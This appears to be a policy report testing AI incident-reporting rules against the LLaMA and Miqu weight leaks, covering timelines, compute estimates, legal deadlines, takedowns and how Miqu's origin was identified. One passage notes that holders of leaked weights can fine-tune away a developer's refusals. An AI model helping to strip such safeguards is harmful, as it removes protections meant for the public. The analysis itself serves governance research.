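# The LLaMA and Miqu leaks as tests of rules for reporting leaked AI model weights

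## What a weight leak is and what a reporting rule must specify

A weight leak occurs when the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it work, become available to people its developer did not authorise. On 3 March 2023 someone publicly posted the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had been sharing with researchers it approved. On 28 January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral posted one of Mistral's models online under the name "miqu-1-70b". At the time neither the European Union nor the United States had a law that specifically required AI developers to report a weight leak. Lawmakers in the EU, in US states and in Congress have since adopted or proposed reporting duties that might cover one, and older rules for governments notifying each other, such as those for nuclear accidents, could serve as examples. None of these rules applied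 to either leak, so how they would have handled LLaMA and Miqu is a counterfactual question.

### Weights and copies

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output in response to an input. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts from more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Developers then save the numbers in ordinary files. To run the model, a computer loads the files and performs a long but fixed series of multiplications and additions. The code for this is usually short and often public.

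So anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without connecting to its developer. The *Open Model Weights Report* from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists this as a benefit of publishing weights, because users can work with a model without giving their data to a third party. When weights leak, the same independence means that the developer cannot see what people do with the copy, refuse a user or switch the model off.

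Holders can also change the weights. They can store each weight at lower precision, which makes a smaller, quantised copy with some loss of accuracy. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 35 at half a byte. Holders can also train the model further on their own data, which makes a derivative model, and can use that training to remove a refusal the developer had put in. The NTIA lists several kinds of weights, including those of the original model, those saved partway through training and those of later fine-tuned versions. A rule that covers "a model" might not cover all of these.

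Nobody can recall published weights, because deleting them from one website does not remove the copies already on other people's disks, and each of those can be copied again. The PromptRiskDB entry *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* quotes a 2024 paper's claim that after a release or a leak, the developer has lost control of the model and cannot retire it. A report therefore cannot get the weights back, but it might help an authority warn others, trace the source or slow the spread in the first hours.

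Weights leave a developer's control in three main ways. The developer may publish them deliberately, which makes an open-weight model and is not a leak. An intruder may copy them. SecurityWeek pointed out in an article on weight security that the developer may never notice this, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. Or someone who holds a copy lawfully may pass it on, as happened with both LLaMA and Miqu. This third route matters for how a rule is worded, because a researcher or customer who uploads a licensed copy, perhaps from a machine the developer has never touched, breaks a promise but does not defeat the developer's security. Words like "breach", "unauthorised access" and "exfiltration" (copying weights out of the place where they are authorised to be) fit that act less well than they fit an intrusion.

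### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting rule must first specify which models and companies it covers. AI laws often set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for California's law and 10^25 for the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Other rules depend on the kind of company, for instance whether the public can buy its shares.

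Within that scope, a reporting rule must specify what event triggers the duty to report. For leaks, the trigger could be the escape of the weights or some harm that follows. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that the duty in Article 73 of the AI Act depends on harm, so a compromised system falls outside it until harm results. By contrast, under South Korea's guidance for its financial sector, the mere concern that an incident may occur is enough, according to the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A harm trigger suits leaks badly because the harm may come many months later and it may be impossible to show that the leaked copy caused it.

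A reporting rule must specify what starts the clock, which need not be the trigger. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation has 72 hours from becoming "aware" of a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, considers an organisation aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The organisation may investigate for a short period before the clock starts. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), starts the clock later in its rule on cybersecurity incidents. Companies have four business days after determining that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important.

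The due date for a report depends on which event starts the clock. Suppose a rule allows five calendar days. A stranger posts a company's weights on the 1st, an employee sees the post on the 4th, engineers confirm on the 8th that the files are genuine, and lawyers conclude on the 12th that the incident is serious. If the clock starts with the posting, the report is due on the 6th, before anyone at the company knows whether there is anything to report. If it starts when the employee sees the post, the report is due on the 9th. Counting from the engineers' confirmation gives the 13th, and counting from the lawyers' conclusion gives the 17th, eleven days after the earliest due date.

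Real delays can be far longer. The SEC cites 2021 figures showing that companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 days (median 56) to disclose it. A public posting should shorten the time to discovery, because people outside the company find the leak.

The unit of a reporting deadline matters as well as its length. Weekend time counts toward a 72-hour deadline but not toward one of four business days. This difference is relevant to both leaks because LLaMA appeared on a Friday and Miqu on a Sunday.

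A reporting rule must also specify who receives the report, because the recipient largely determines what can happen next. A data-protection authority can order a company to inform the people affected, and a cybersecurity agency can warn other companies. The SEC wrote its rule for investors, who can sell their shares.

The GDPR requires a breach report to include at least the nature of the breach, rough numbers of people and records affected, a contact, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or proposed. The organisation may supply these in phases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a similar approach at the European Commission, which asks for only a likely cause at first and the definitive cause in the final report. The same paper lists how to record uncertain dates as an unsettled question. The date of a leak is almost always uncertain, because the first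 public posting may not be the first unauthorised copy. An early report would be most useful if it identified the model and the files, gave the earliest known posting, and stated who held lawful copies.

Existing reporting rules differ most on confidentiality. The SEC's rule requires a public filing, which can be delayed only if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety. When companies objected that publicity would tip off attackers, the SEC reduced the technical detail it required but kept the filing public. By contrast, reports under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) stay confidential, apart from anonymised information. Confidentiality has an advantage for leaked weights, since a public notice also tells people what to search for. It may also lead to more reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that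 fear of exposing intellectual property causes under-reporting, and points to European aviation, where reporting is partly mandatory but the rules require de-identification and protect those who report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a similar American system, in which NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports for the aviation regulator.

### Two passes and two dates

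This report tests each rule twice. The first test applies the rule as written, including its scope. If the rule didn't cover a model that small or a company of that kind, nobody would have had to report the leak, and that is a finding about the rule. But this result would leave most of the rule untested. Compute thresholds are aimed at the most capable models of their day, and a future leak may well involve a model far above them. The second test therefore treats the model as in scope and checks whether this kind of leak would trigger a report, when the report would be due, who would receive it, and what the recipient could still have done by then.

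Each deadline also has two counts, one from the posting date (3 March 2023 for LLaMA and 28 January 2024 for Miqu) and one from the acknowledgement date, the first day on which the company's actions show that it knew of the leak (6 March 2023 for Meta and 31 January 2024 for Mistral). Either company may have known sooner, so if a rule's clock starts when the company learns of the leak, the true due date probably lies between the two results. If the clock starts with an internal decision, such as a company's finding of materiality under the SEC's rule, no public date exists and both starting dates are only substitutes.

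In both cases, the company acknowledged the leak three days after the weights were posted. Under a 72-hour rule that counted from posting, each report would have been due the same day the company first showed that it knew.

### The law in March 2023 and January 2024

One European and three American instruments come closest to having covered the leaks when they happened.

The GDPR was in force on both dates, and its definition of a breach includes unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The EDPB makes clear that an incident can start inside an organisation as well as with an outside attacker, so a lawful holder who passes on a copy could cause a breach. But the rule covers only incidents that involve personal data, and it is unclear whether weights contain any. A language model learns from text about real people and can sometimes reproduce it, although its files hold no list of names to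 look up.

Regulators took up this question only after both leaks, and they disagreed. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority concluded that large language models do not store personal data, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* recounts. That December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, and that authorities must judge this case by case. The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common position. So in 2023 and early 2024 it was unclear whether the duty to notify applied to a leak of weights. Even a company that took the stricter view could have argued that the leak was unlikely to put individuals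 at risk, which removes the duty. A report would also have gone to an authority whose main remedy, informing the people affected, makes little sense when nobody can identify them.

The SEC's rule did not apply to either leak. Most public companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, nine months after the LLaMA leak. The rule was in force when Miqu leaked, but it did not cover Mistral because Mistral was a private company.

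Even if scope and timing were not obstacles, the SEC's definition of an incident would fit the LLaMA leak awkwardly. It covers an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" information systems that the company owns or uses. Accidental exposure counts, and so can theft of intellectual property that causes harm only later. But Meta neither owns nor uses a researcher's own computer. Meta would also have had to conclude that the leak was material, which seems unlikely for a research model it was giving away.

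If both rules had nevertheless applied, the reports would have been due on these dates, taking the SEC's clock to start on the day shown:

| Deadline | LLaMA, from posting | LLaMA, from acknowledgement | Miqu, from posting | Miqu, from acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 72 hours | 6 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 3 February 2024 |
| SEC, four business days | 9 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 1 February 2024 | 6 February 2024 |

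Weekends explain the uneven spacing in the second row, where the same three-day gap becomes one day for LLaMA and five days for Miqu.

CIRCIA would have been a more natural fit than the SEC's rule, because it requires companies to report to a cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. But it covers only companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and its reporting duties do not take effect until the agency adopts rules, which it had not done at the time of either leak.

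Executive Order 14110 was the only one of these instruments to mention model weights. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, after the LLaMA leak. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies developing certain powerful models to provide information "on an ongoing basis", including who owned and possessed the weights and how the company protected them. The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024, the day Miqu appeared. The order set no deadline for reporting a leak, so a company could presumably have waited until its next routine report to disclose one.

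Miqu was also far too small to meet the general threshold, which was 10^26 training operations until Commerce set its own criteria. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text). On that estimate, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers then typically trained on a few trillion. It is also unclear whether an American order could have bound a French company.

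The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before anyone could test it on a larger leak. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that the United States still had no single federal law aimed at the developers of highly capable AI, and no broad duty on them to disclose dangerous events publicly before concrete harm had occurred.

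## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, a week before the leak. In Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered the models to researchers who lacked the computing power to train their own, and explained that it would approve applicants case by case. The main events, counted from the posting date, were these:

| Date in 2023 | Days from posting | Event |
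|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −7 | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications |
| 3 March | 0 | Someone posts the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board |
| 5 March | 2 | A download link that Meta had issued, and that the leaker had exposed, stops working |
| 6 March | 3 | Meta asks Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to remove copies |
| 20 March | 17 | Meta's agent sends a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code |
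| 6 June | 95 | Two US senators write to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |

### The models and who could have them

LLaMA was a set of four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's research division, FAIR, trained them between December 2022 and February 2023, according to Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, so they were almost new when they leaked. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLaMA* that they wanted a model that would be cheap to run, even if that made it more expensive to train, so they trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text. The 13-billion-weight model ran on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. The largest was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. This design made the leak more significant because people with modest hardware could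 use what they downloaded.

Applicants filled in a Google form linked from Meta's *LLaMA* page on GitHub. If Meta approved them, it emailed them a signed link, a web address containing a code that unlocked the download. Under the *LLaMA License Agreement*, they could copy, distribute and modify the software for their own non-commercial research, but they could not transfer or sublicense that permission. Nothing technical stopped them from passing the files on, so Meta relied on each recipient's promise to follow the license. In June, the senators were still asking how many recipients there had been and how Meta had vetted them.

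LLaMA's training compute decides whether many AI laws would cover it. Of the six operations per weight per token in the usual estimate, two go on making a prediction with the weight (a multiplication and an addition) and about four on working out how to adjust it. For the largest model, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

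The same sum for all four, using the exact sizes that Touvron and colleagues list:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| 33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10^23 |

The hardware figures allow a rough check of the compute estimate. Touvron and colleagues report that training the largest model took 2,048 A100 processors about 21 days, or some 3.7 billion processor-seconds. Dividing the estimate by that gives just under 150 trillion operations per second for each processor. The A100's rated maximum is 312 trillion, and large training runs commonly achieve about half of the maximum, so the estimate looks sound. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is 18 times the estimate, and the estimate is certainly not wrong by that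 much. California's threshold of 10^26 is about 180 times the estimate. Even the four training runs combined used fewer than 10^24 operations.

### The torrent and the link inside it

The leaker used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other. Because the files didn't depend on a central server, Meta couldn't stop them from spreading by shutting one down.

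The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the 4chan post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at around 9:45 p.m. on Thursday, Indian time. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones don't explain the difference. The 3 March date is better supported, though only by two outlets to one. If the magazine is right, any deadline that runs from posting would fall about a day earlier.

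The magazine adds that the poster used the name "llamanon" and chose a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone then filed a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and proposed that Meta add the torrent link to its instructions. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the application process. The request also put notice of the leak where Meta's staff might see it, although an unread pull request would not prove that the company knew about the leak.

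The leaker had also mistakenly included in the torrent the signed download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge on 6 March that his own copy of the weights came from Meta's servers. In the interview transcript, which he published under his username as shawwn (2023), he said that he had started the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the link, which still worked. He used it to download the weights at up to 220 megabytes per second, then posted a script on GitHub so that other people could do the same.

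There is evidence for Presser's story beyond his word. His notes on the script, shawwn's *llama-dl* (2023), describe a test that other people could repeat while Meta's link worked. A torrent includes a digital fingerprint for each piece of its files, and BitTorrent software shares only pieces that match. When Presser gave his software the files from Meta's link, it began sharing them immediately, so the leaked files were identical to the ones on Meta's server. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, separately told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched. A later version of Presser's notes gives the total size as 235 gigabytes. The four models' 117 billion weights should take up that much space at two bytes each, which suggests that these were full copies and not quantised ones.

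Presser doubted that a Meta employee had leaked the weights, because Meta sent links like the one in the torrent to outside applicants it had approved. He expected that Meta could identify the leaker by searching its records for that link. Analytics India Magazine likewise thought the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. If so, Meta probably had a name, or at least an email address, within days.

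According to Presser, the people who used the link afterwards were downloading from Meta's own server and, unlike the leaker, had no authorisation to do so. A rule about incidents on a company's own systems, like the SEC's, therefore fits those later downloads much better than it fits the original upload.

### What Meta knew and what it told reporters

The exposed link had stopped working by 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March, about two hours after Presser publicised it. Presser assumed that Meta had "figured out what we were up to". If he was right, Meta knew of the leak at least a day before it was acknowledged on 6 March.

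But the link may have expired automatically. Meta warns in its later download instructions for Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, that links expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. The leaker's link was in a torrent posted on 3 March, so it had already lasted longer than 24 hours. A download limit would still explain the timing fairly well, because Presser had just sent many people to the link. An automatic cut-off would not be evidence of what anyone at Meta knew.

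Meta's requests to Hugging Face are better evidence, since a company is unlikely to ask a website to remove its property unless it believes that the property is there. A staff member at Hugging Face, osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, announced one such request and invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it in public. The notice has no date. However, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted an almost identical notice on 7 March, so Meta must have made at least one request by about the 6th. (Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, apparently by mistake, because the person who shared it was Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.)

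Meta was much less direct with reporters. A spokesperson wrote to Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. CyberScoop received the same wording, and The Verge attributed it to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI. The word "tried" leaves open whether anyone succeeded. Someone also seems to have gone through the approval process and then given the files away, which is not quite the same as circumventing it, though that person may have lied on the form.

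Meta refused to answer when The Verge asked whether the leaked files were genuine and where they had come from. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) noted that Meta made clear it would not give up its open research practices. Meta did not explain, in its statement to reporters or its takedown notices, how the copy got out or who was responsible.

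There is also no public sign that Meta told any authority about the leak before the press reported it, though the best evidence is indirect. When the two senators, whose subcommittee was working on AI, wrote to Meta in June, they relied on the company's announcement, its research paper and model card, and news articles. They mentioned no earlier notice to anyone in government. Meta could have contacted an agency privately, but if it did, the senators apparently had not heard about it by then.

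### The notice to GitHub

On 20 March, more than two weeks after Presser published his script, a company called OpSec Online sent GitHub a copyright notice on Meta's behalf (Meta, 2023). The notice named one repository (a project's folder of files), Presser's llama-dl. OpSec added that it had looked at a representative number of forks, the copies of a repository that other users make in their own accounts, and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories and the complaint covered all or most of the forks, GitHub followed its procedure for such cases and applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, including Presser's.

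This almost certainly wasn't a large removal of leaked weights. A surviving copy of Presser's repository contains only a page of notes and a short download script. A fork starts as an exact copy, so each one held the same two files unless its owner had added something. The script first downloaded the weights from Meta's server. Within about 75 minutes of that link closing, it was downloading them from a copy that Presser had put on Cloudflare, a commercial hosting service.

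The 403 repositories that GitHub removed held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. Removing them may still have helped contain the leak a little, because the script was much easier to use than a torrent. Meta's notice covered such scripts, since it complained that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads. But it did not mention the Cloudflare copy, and it could not stop the torrent. Counting the 403 repositories as 403 copies of LLaMA therefore overstates both the spread of the weights and Meta's success in containing it.

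### Whether copyright covers weights

The GitHub notice and the requests to Hugging Face both depended on Meta's claim to own a copyright in LLaMA. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice can avoid liability for its users' infringement, so it has a good reason to comply without judging the claim. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and the website will then normally restore the material unless the copyright owner sues.

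Meta's licence bound the leaker, who had accepted it and then broken it, but not people who found the torrent on 4chan and had never accepted it. Against them, Meta had to rely on something like copyright. It worded the licence as a permission under its "copyright interests", thereby assuming that it had some.

The argument against Meta is that copyright does not protect weights at all. US law protects original expression by human authors. Meta's researchers wrote the training code and selected the data, but an automatic procedure set the numbers, and no person chose any of them to express something. The weights also serve only to make the model compute its outputs, and copyright does not cover systems or methods of operation. A related argument relies on the merger doctrine, under which courts decline to protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because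 doing so would amount to protecting the idea. On this view, the numbers cannot be separated from their function.

Some people also argue that nobody can own LLaMA's weights because Meta trained the models on public data. This argument is weaker, because text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. Touvron and colleagues list Books3, a collection that includes many copyrighted books, among LLaMA's training sources. Presser, against whom Meta was asserting copyright, had created this unlicensed collection himself.

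Meta could reply that selecting and arranging the training data took creative judgement and that the weights embody it, much as copyright can protect an original selection of unprotected facts. This argument seems weak, because nobody arranged the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Meta's claim to its code would have been far stronger, but Meta had already published the code. GitHub's removal of the repositories did not settle whether copyright protects the weights, because GitHub does not decide whether copyright claims are valid.

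### The senators' letter

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), sent Zuckerberg nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. They put "leak" in quotation marks. In their view, Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, and it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand.

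Many of the senators' questions were about the decision to release LLaMA. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the weights reaching unauthorised people, whom it had consulted, and what safeguards it had put in place. They asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the models through an online interface or a restricted environment on Meta's own computers, which would have kept the weights under its control. They also asked at what point Meta considered a model too capable to make public. Two further questions were about privacy, including whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts or other data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

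The senators asked what Meta had done after the leak to limit the damage and track how people were using LLaMA, and what it had changed about how it shared models. They also requested copies of any takedown notices. But they did not ask when Meta had learned of the leak, how the weights had got out, who had leaked them, or whether Meta had told any authority. A reporting duty with a standard form would probably have produced this basic information without relying on Congress to ask for it.

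It is unclear whether Meta ever answered in writing. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research".

### Critics of the release and defenders of open research

Critics objected more to Meta's decision to hand out the weights than to its handling of the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody fully knew what these models could do, each widely distributed model gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous capability. Anthropic competes with Meta and keeps its own models closed, so Clark has an interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

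The senators argued that a company can correct a closed model when people misuse it, which Meta could no longer do with LLaMA. They reported that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA would write it. This comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to behave as an assistant and LLaMA was a raw model, but it still shows what the leaked model would do.

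Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had sought a middle way and ended up "in the worst place of all". After the leak, people who respected the licence still needed approval to use LLaMA, while anyone willing to ignore it could use the model freely. The public therefore lost most of the benefit of openness but still bore the risk.

Defenders of open models doubted that the risk was large. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge quoted, said that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models but that there seemed to be no documented cases. This was a fair description of early 2023, but it was weak evidence about LLaMA, which had been publicly available for less than a week. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open alternative to LLaMA, argued that spammers already had much cheaper ways to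 write their messages. Di Ferrante feared that without open systems, only OpenAI and a few others would be able to offer complex models.

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam. But he told VentureBeat that it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and that regulating how people use a technology was often better than regulating who can get it. He also thought that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered even better. His point is reasonable for the long run, but Falcon came out almost three months after the leak, so its release doesn't show that an early warning to an authority would have been pointless.

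These defences are of open release, which someone can support while opposing leaks. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models, told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they share research with, and so "make it harder for people to release things". Meta still released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, this time with a licence that allowed most commercial use.

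## The Miqu leak of January 2024

The model in the second leak was built on Llama 2. Mistral, which was known for publishing its models' weights, had retrained the 70-billion-parameter version for a few early customers. On 28 January 2024 an account called miqudev posted the result on Hugging Face as "miqu-1-70b". Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where it had come from.

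| Date | Days from posting | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2023 | about −125 | Mistral finishes retraining Llama 2 |
| 28 January 2024 | 0 | miqudev uploads the first files, and someone posts a link on 4chan |
| 30 January | 2 | Users of X publish a benchmark score and a comparison with Mistral's paid model |
| 31 January | 3 | Mensch confirms the leak on X and, by that evening, has proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page |
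| 4 February | 7 | miqudev is still replying to comments on Hugging Face |

### From the upload to the confirmation

The edit history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page starts with a 25.5-gigabyte file and a 477-byte description. Files of 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes followed. All three were quantised copies, storing 70 billion weights at about 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits each, compared with 16 in a full copy. The description contained little beyond an instruction to write prompts in Mistral's format.

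According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day. A commenter on the Slashdot story *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* boasted that people on "lmg", a 4chan thread about language models, learned things days before outlets like VentureBeat.

VentureBeat dates the upload only to "on or about" 28 January, while TechBriefly (2024) gives that date without qualification, and neither gives an hour. Mensch's confirmation is easier to time because X generates each post's ID from the time of posting. A Hugging Face user linked to Mensch's post in *Ethical issue(s)*, and the ID in the link corresponds to about 16:56 UTC on 31 January. If the upload date is right, Mensch posted between 65 and 89 hours after the upload, so the public record doesn't show whether Mistral acknowledged the leak within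 72 hours.

### How outsiders identified the model

Some people suspected, with some reason, that Mistral itself had leaked the model. Willison recounts that Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023 as an 87-gigabyte torrent and published a proper description only three days later. Unexplained files in Mistral's format looked a bit like another such release.

Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". That reading turned out to fit the facts, but the name was very weak evidence because an uploader can choose any name. "Miqu" also sounds like Miku, a virtual singer whose picture users kept adding to the page.

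The prompt format was only slightly better evidence of Miqu's origin. Developers train chat models to expect a particular arrangement of markers around the user's words, and a model usually works best with the arrangement it learned. But Mistral had published its format along with its open-weight models, so anyone training their own model could have used it. The format showed that Miqu's maker had some connection with Mistral's models, perhaps no more than having downloaded one.

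Benchmark scores attracted the most attention. On 30 January an X user called N8 Programs reported that the middle-sized file scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, above every model except OpenAI's GPT-4. That put it ahead of Mistral Medium, Mistral's best model at the time, which customers could use only through the company's servers. EQ-Bench, which Paech (2023) created, has 60 questions in which a model must predict how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. The next day another user posted that Miqu came just behind Mistral Medium on a different test, MT-Bench. Second State, a software company, reproduced the post.

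Scores like these measure how good a model is, and two unrelated models can be equally good. They are also noisy. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *Is the difference really significant?* cited an average variation of 2.93% between repeated runs of EQ-Bench, which is about 2.4 points at the 82.91 the benchmark's maintainer got for Miqu. The scores did narrow Miqu's possible origins slightly, by making it less likely that the model was an amateur's first attempt.

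Miqu's answers were much better evidence. Also on 30 January, the X user Teortaxes posted a comparison of them with answers from Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a website where people could try that model. Demirkol (2024) reproduces the post in *Mistral Medium leak confirmed*. Teortaxes accepted that a prankster's model might know the standard puzzles, but did not believe that a prankster would have tuned it to phrase its answers identically to Mistral Medium's in Russian too.

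Another plausible explanation was that someone with access to Mistral Medium had collected its answers and trained another model to imitate them. In a discussion that mrfakename opened on the model's page, a user guessed that Miqu was a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parts for each word) trained on Mistral Medium's output. Another user replied that it was not a mixture of experts and asked whether anyone could see a router, the part that chooses between experts, in the file. This refuted the guess about the design, but Miqu could still have been trained to imitate Mistral Medium. The Russian answers made imitation less likely but did not rule it out, because a habit of phrasing learned in one language can carry over to another.

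One comment in that discussion closely matched Mensch's account. Its writer called the model "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01" and thought Mistral had probably built it on the Llama design, possibly for a quick presentation to investors. If the name was genuine, the writer may have had inside information. But the comment has no visible date, so it doesn't show that anybody outside Mistral and its customers had the right answer before 31 January.

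The clues made a link to Mistral likely by 30 January. They did not establish that Miqu was Mistral Medium, because two models from the same company, trained on much of the same data, could well give similar answers. Mensch's post did not confirm it either, despite Demirkol's headline. Mensch called Miqu "an old model" and did not mention Mistral Medium.

Outsiders could also have compared the weights directly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues did this a year later in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their test relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of units in each layer of a language model. The random numbers a model starts with determine which unit ends up in which role. Further training largely preserves that arrangement, whereas two models trained separately would share it only by chance.

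Zhu and colleagues paired each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, checked whether the pairs came out in the same order, and combined the results across layers. For Llama 2 70B and a converted copy of Miqu, the probability that independently trained models would match this closely was below 2.2 × 10^−308, roughly the smallest number their software could handle. Two other models with the same design as Llama 2 70B gave unremarkable values of 0.57 and 0.54.

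This is about as conclusive as statistical evidence gets on whether Miqu derives from Llama 2, but it cannot show who did the retraining. In January 2024 it might even have led people to credit a hobbyist instead of Mistral, since hobbyists were building many models on Llama 2 and Mistral was known for training its own.

Mistral did not have this difficulty, because it held the original weights and could compare them with a leaked file as soon as it had downloaded one.

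### What Mensch disclosed about the model

Mensch wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of a model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He explained that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working with a few selected customers. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

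A list of models in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) dates the two original Mistral 7B repositories to 20 and 27 September 2023. So Miqu was about four months old when it leaked. Because Meta had released Llama 2 only in July 2023, Mistral could have spent at most about ten weeks on the retraining.

The training compute of the base model is straightforward to estimate. Zhu and colleagues describe 750 billion tokens as 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2, which makes the total 2 trillion. The usual rule of six operations per weight per token then gives:

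6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one and a half times the estimate for the largest LLaMA model. Mistral has not published how many tokens it added in retraining, but the number would have to be enormous to matter under laws that use compute thresholds. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have taken almost 22 trillion more tokens, eleven times what Meta used for all of Llama 2, and a new company could hardly have managed that in ten weeks. If Mistral added 750 billion tokens, which would already be a lot for retraining, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

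### What the watermark could show

A watermark in model weights is a pattern that the owner plants and can later detect by examining the weights or by checking the model's response to a secret prompt. If every copy has the same pattern, finding it shows who made the model. To find out whose copy leaked, the owner needs a different pattern for each recipient.

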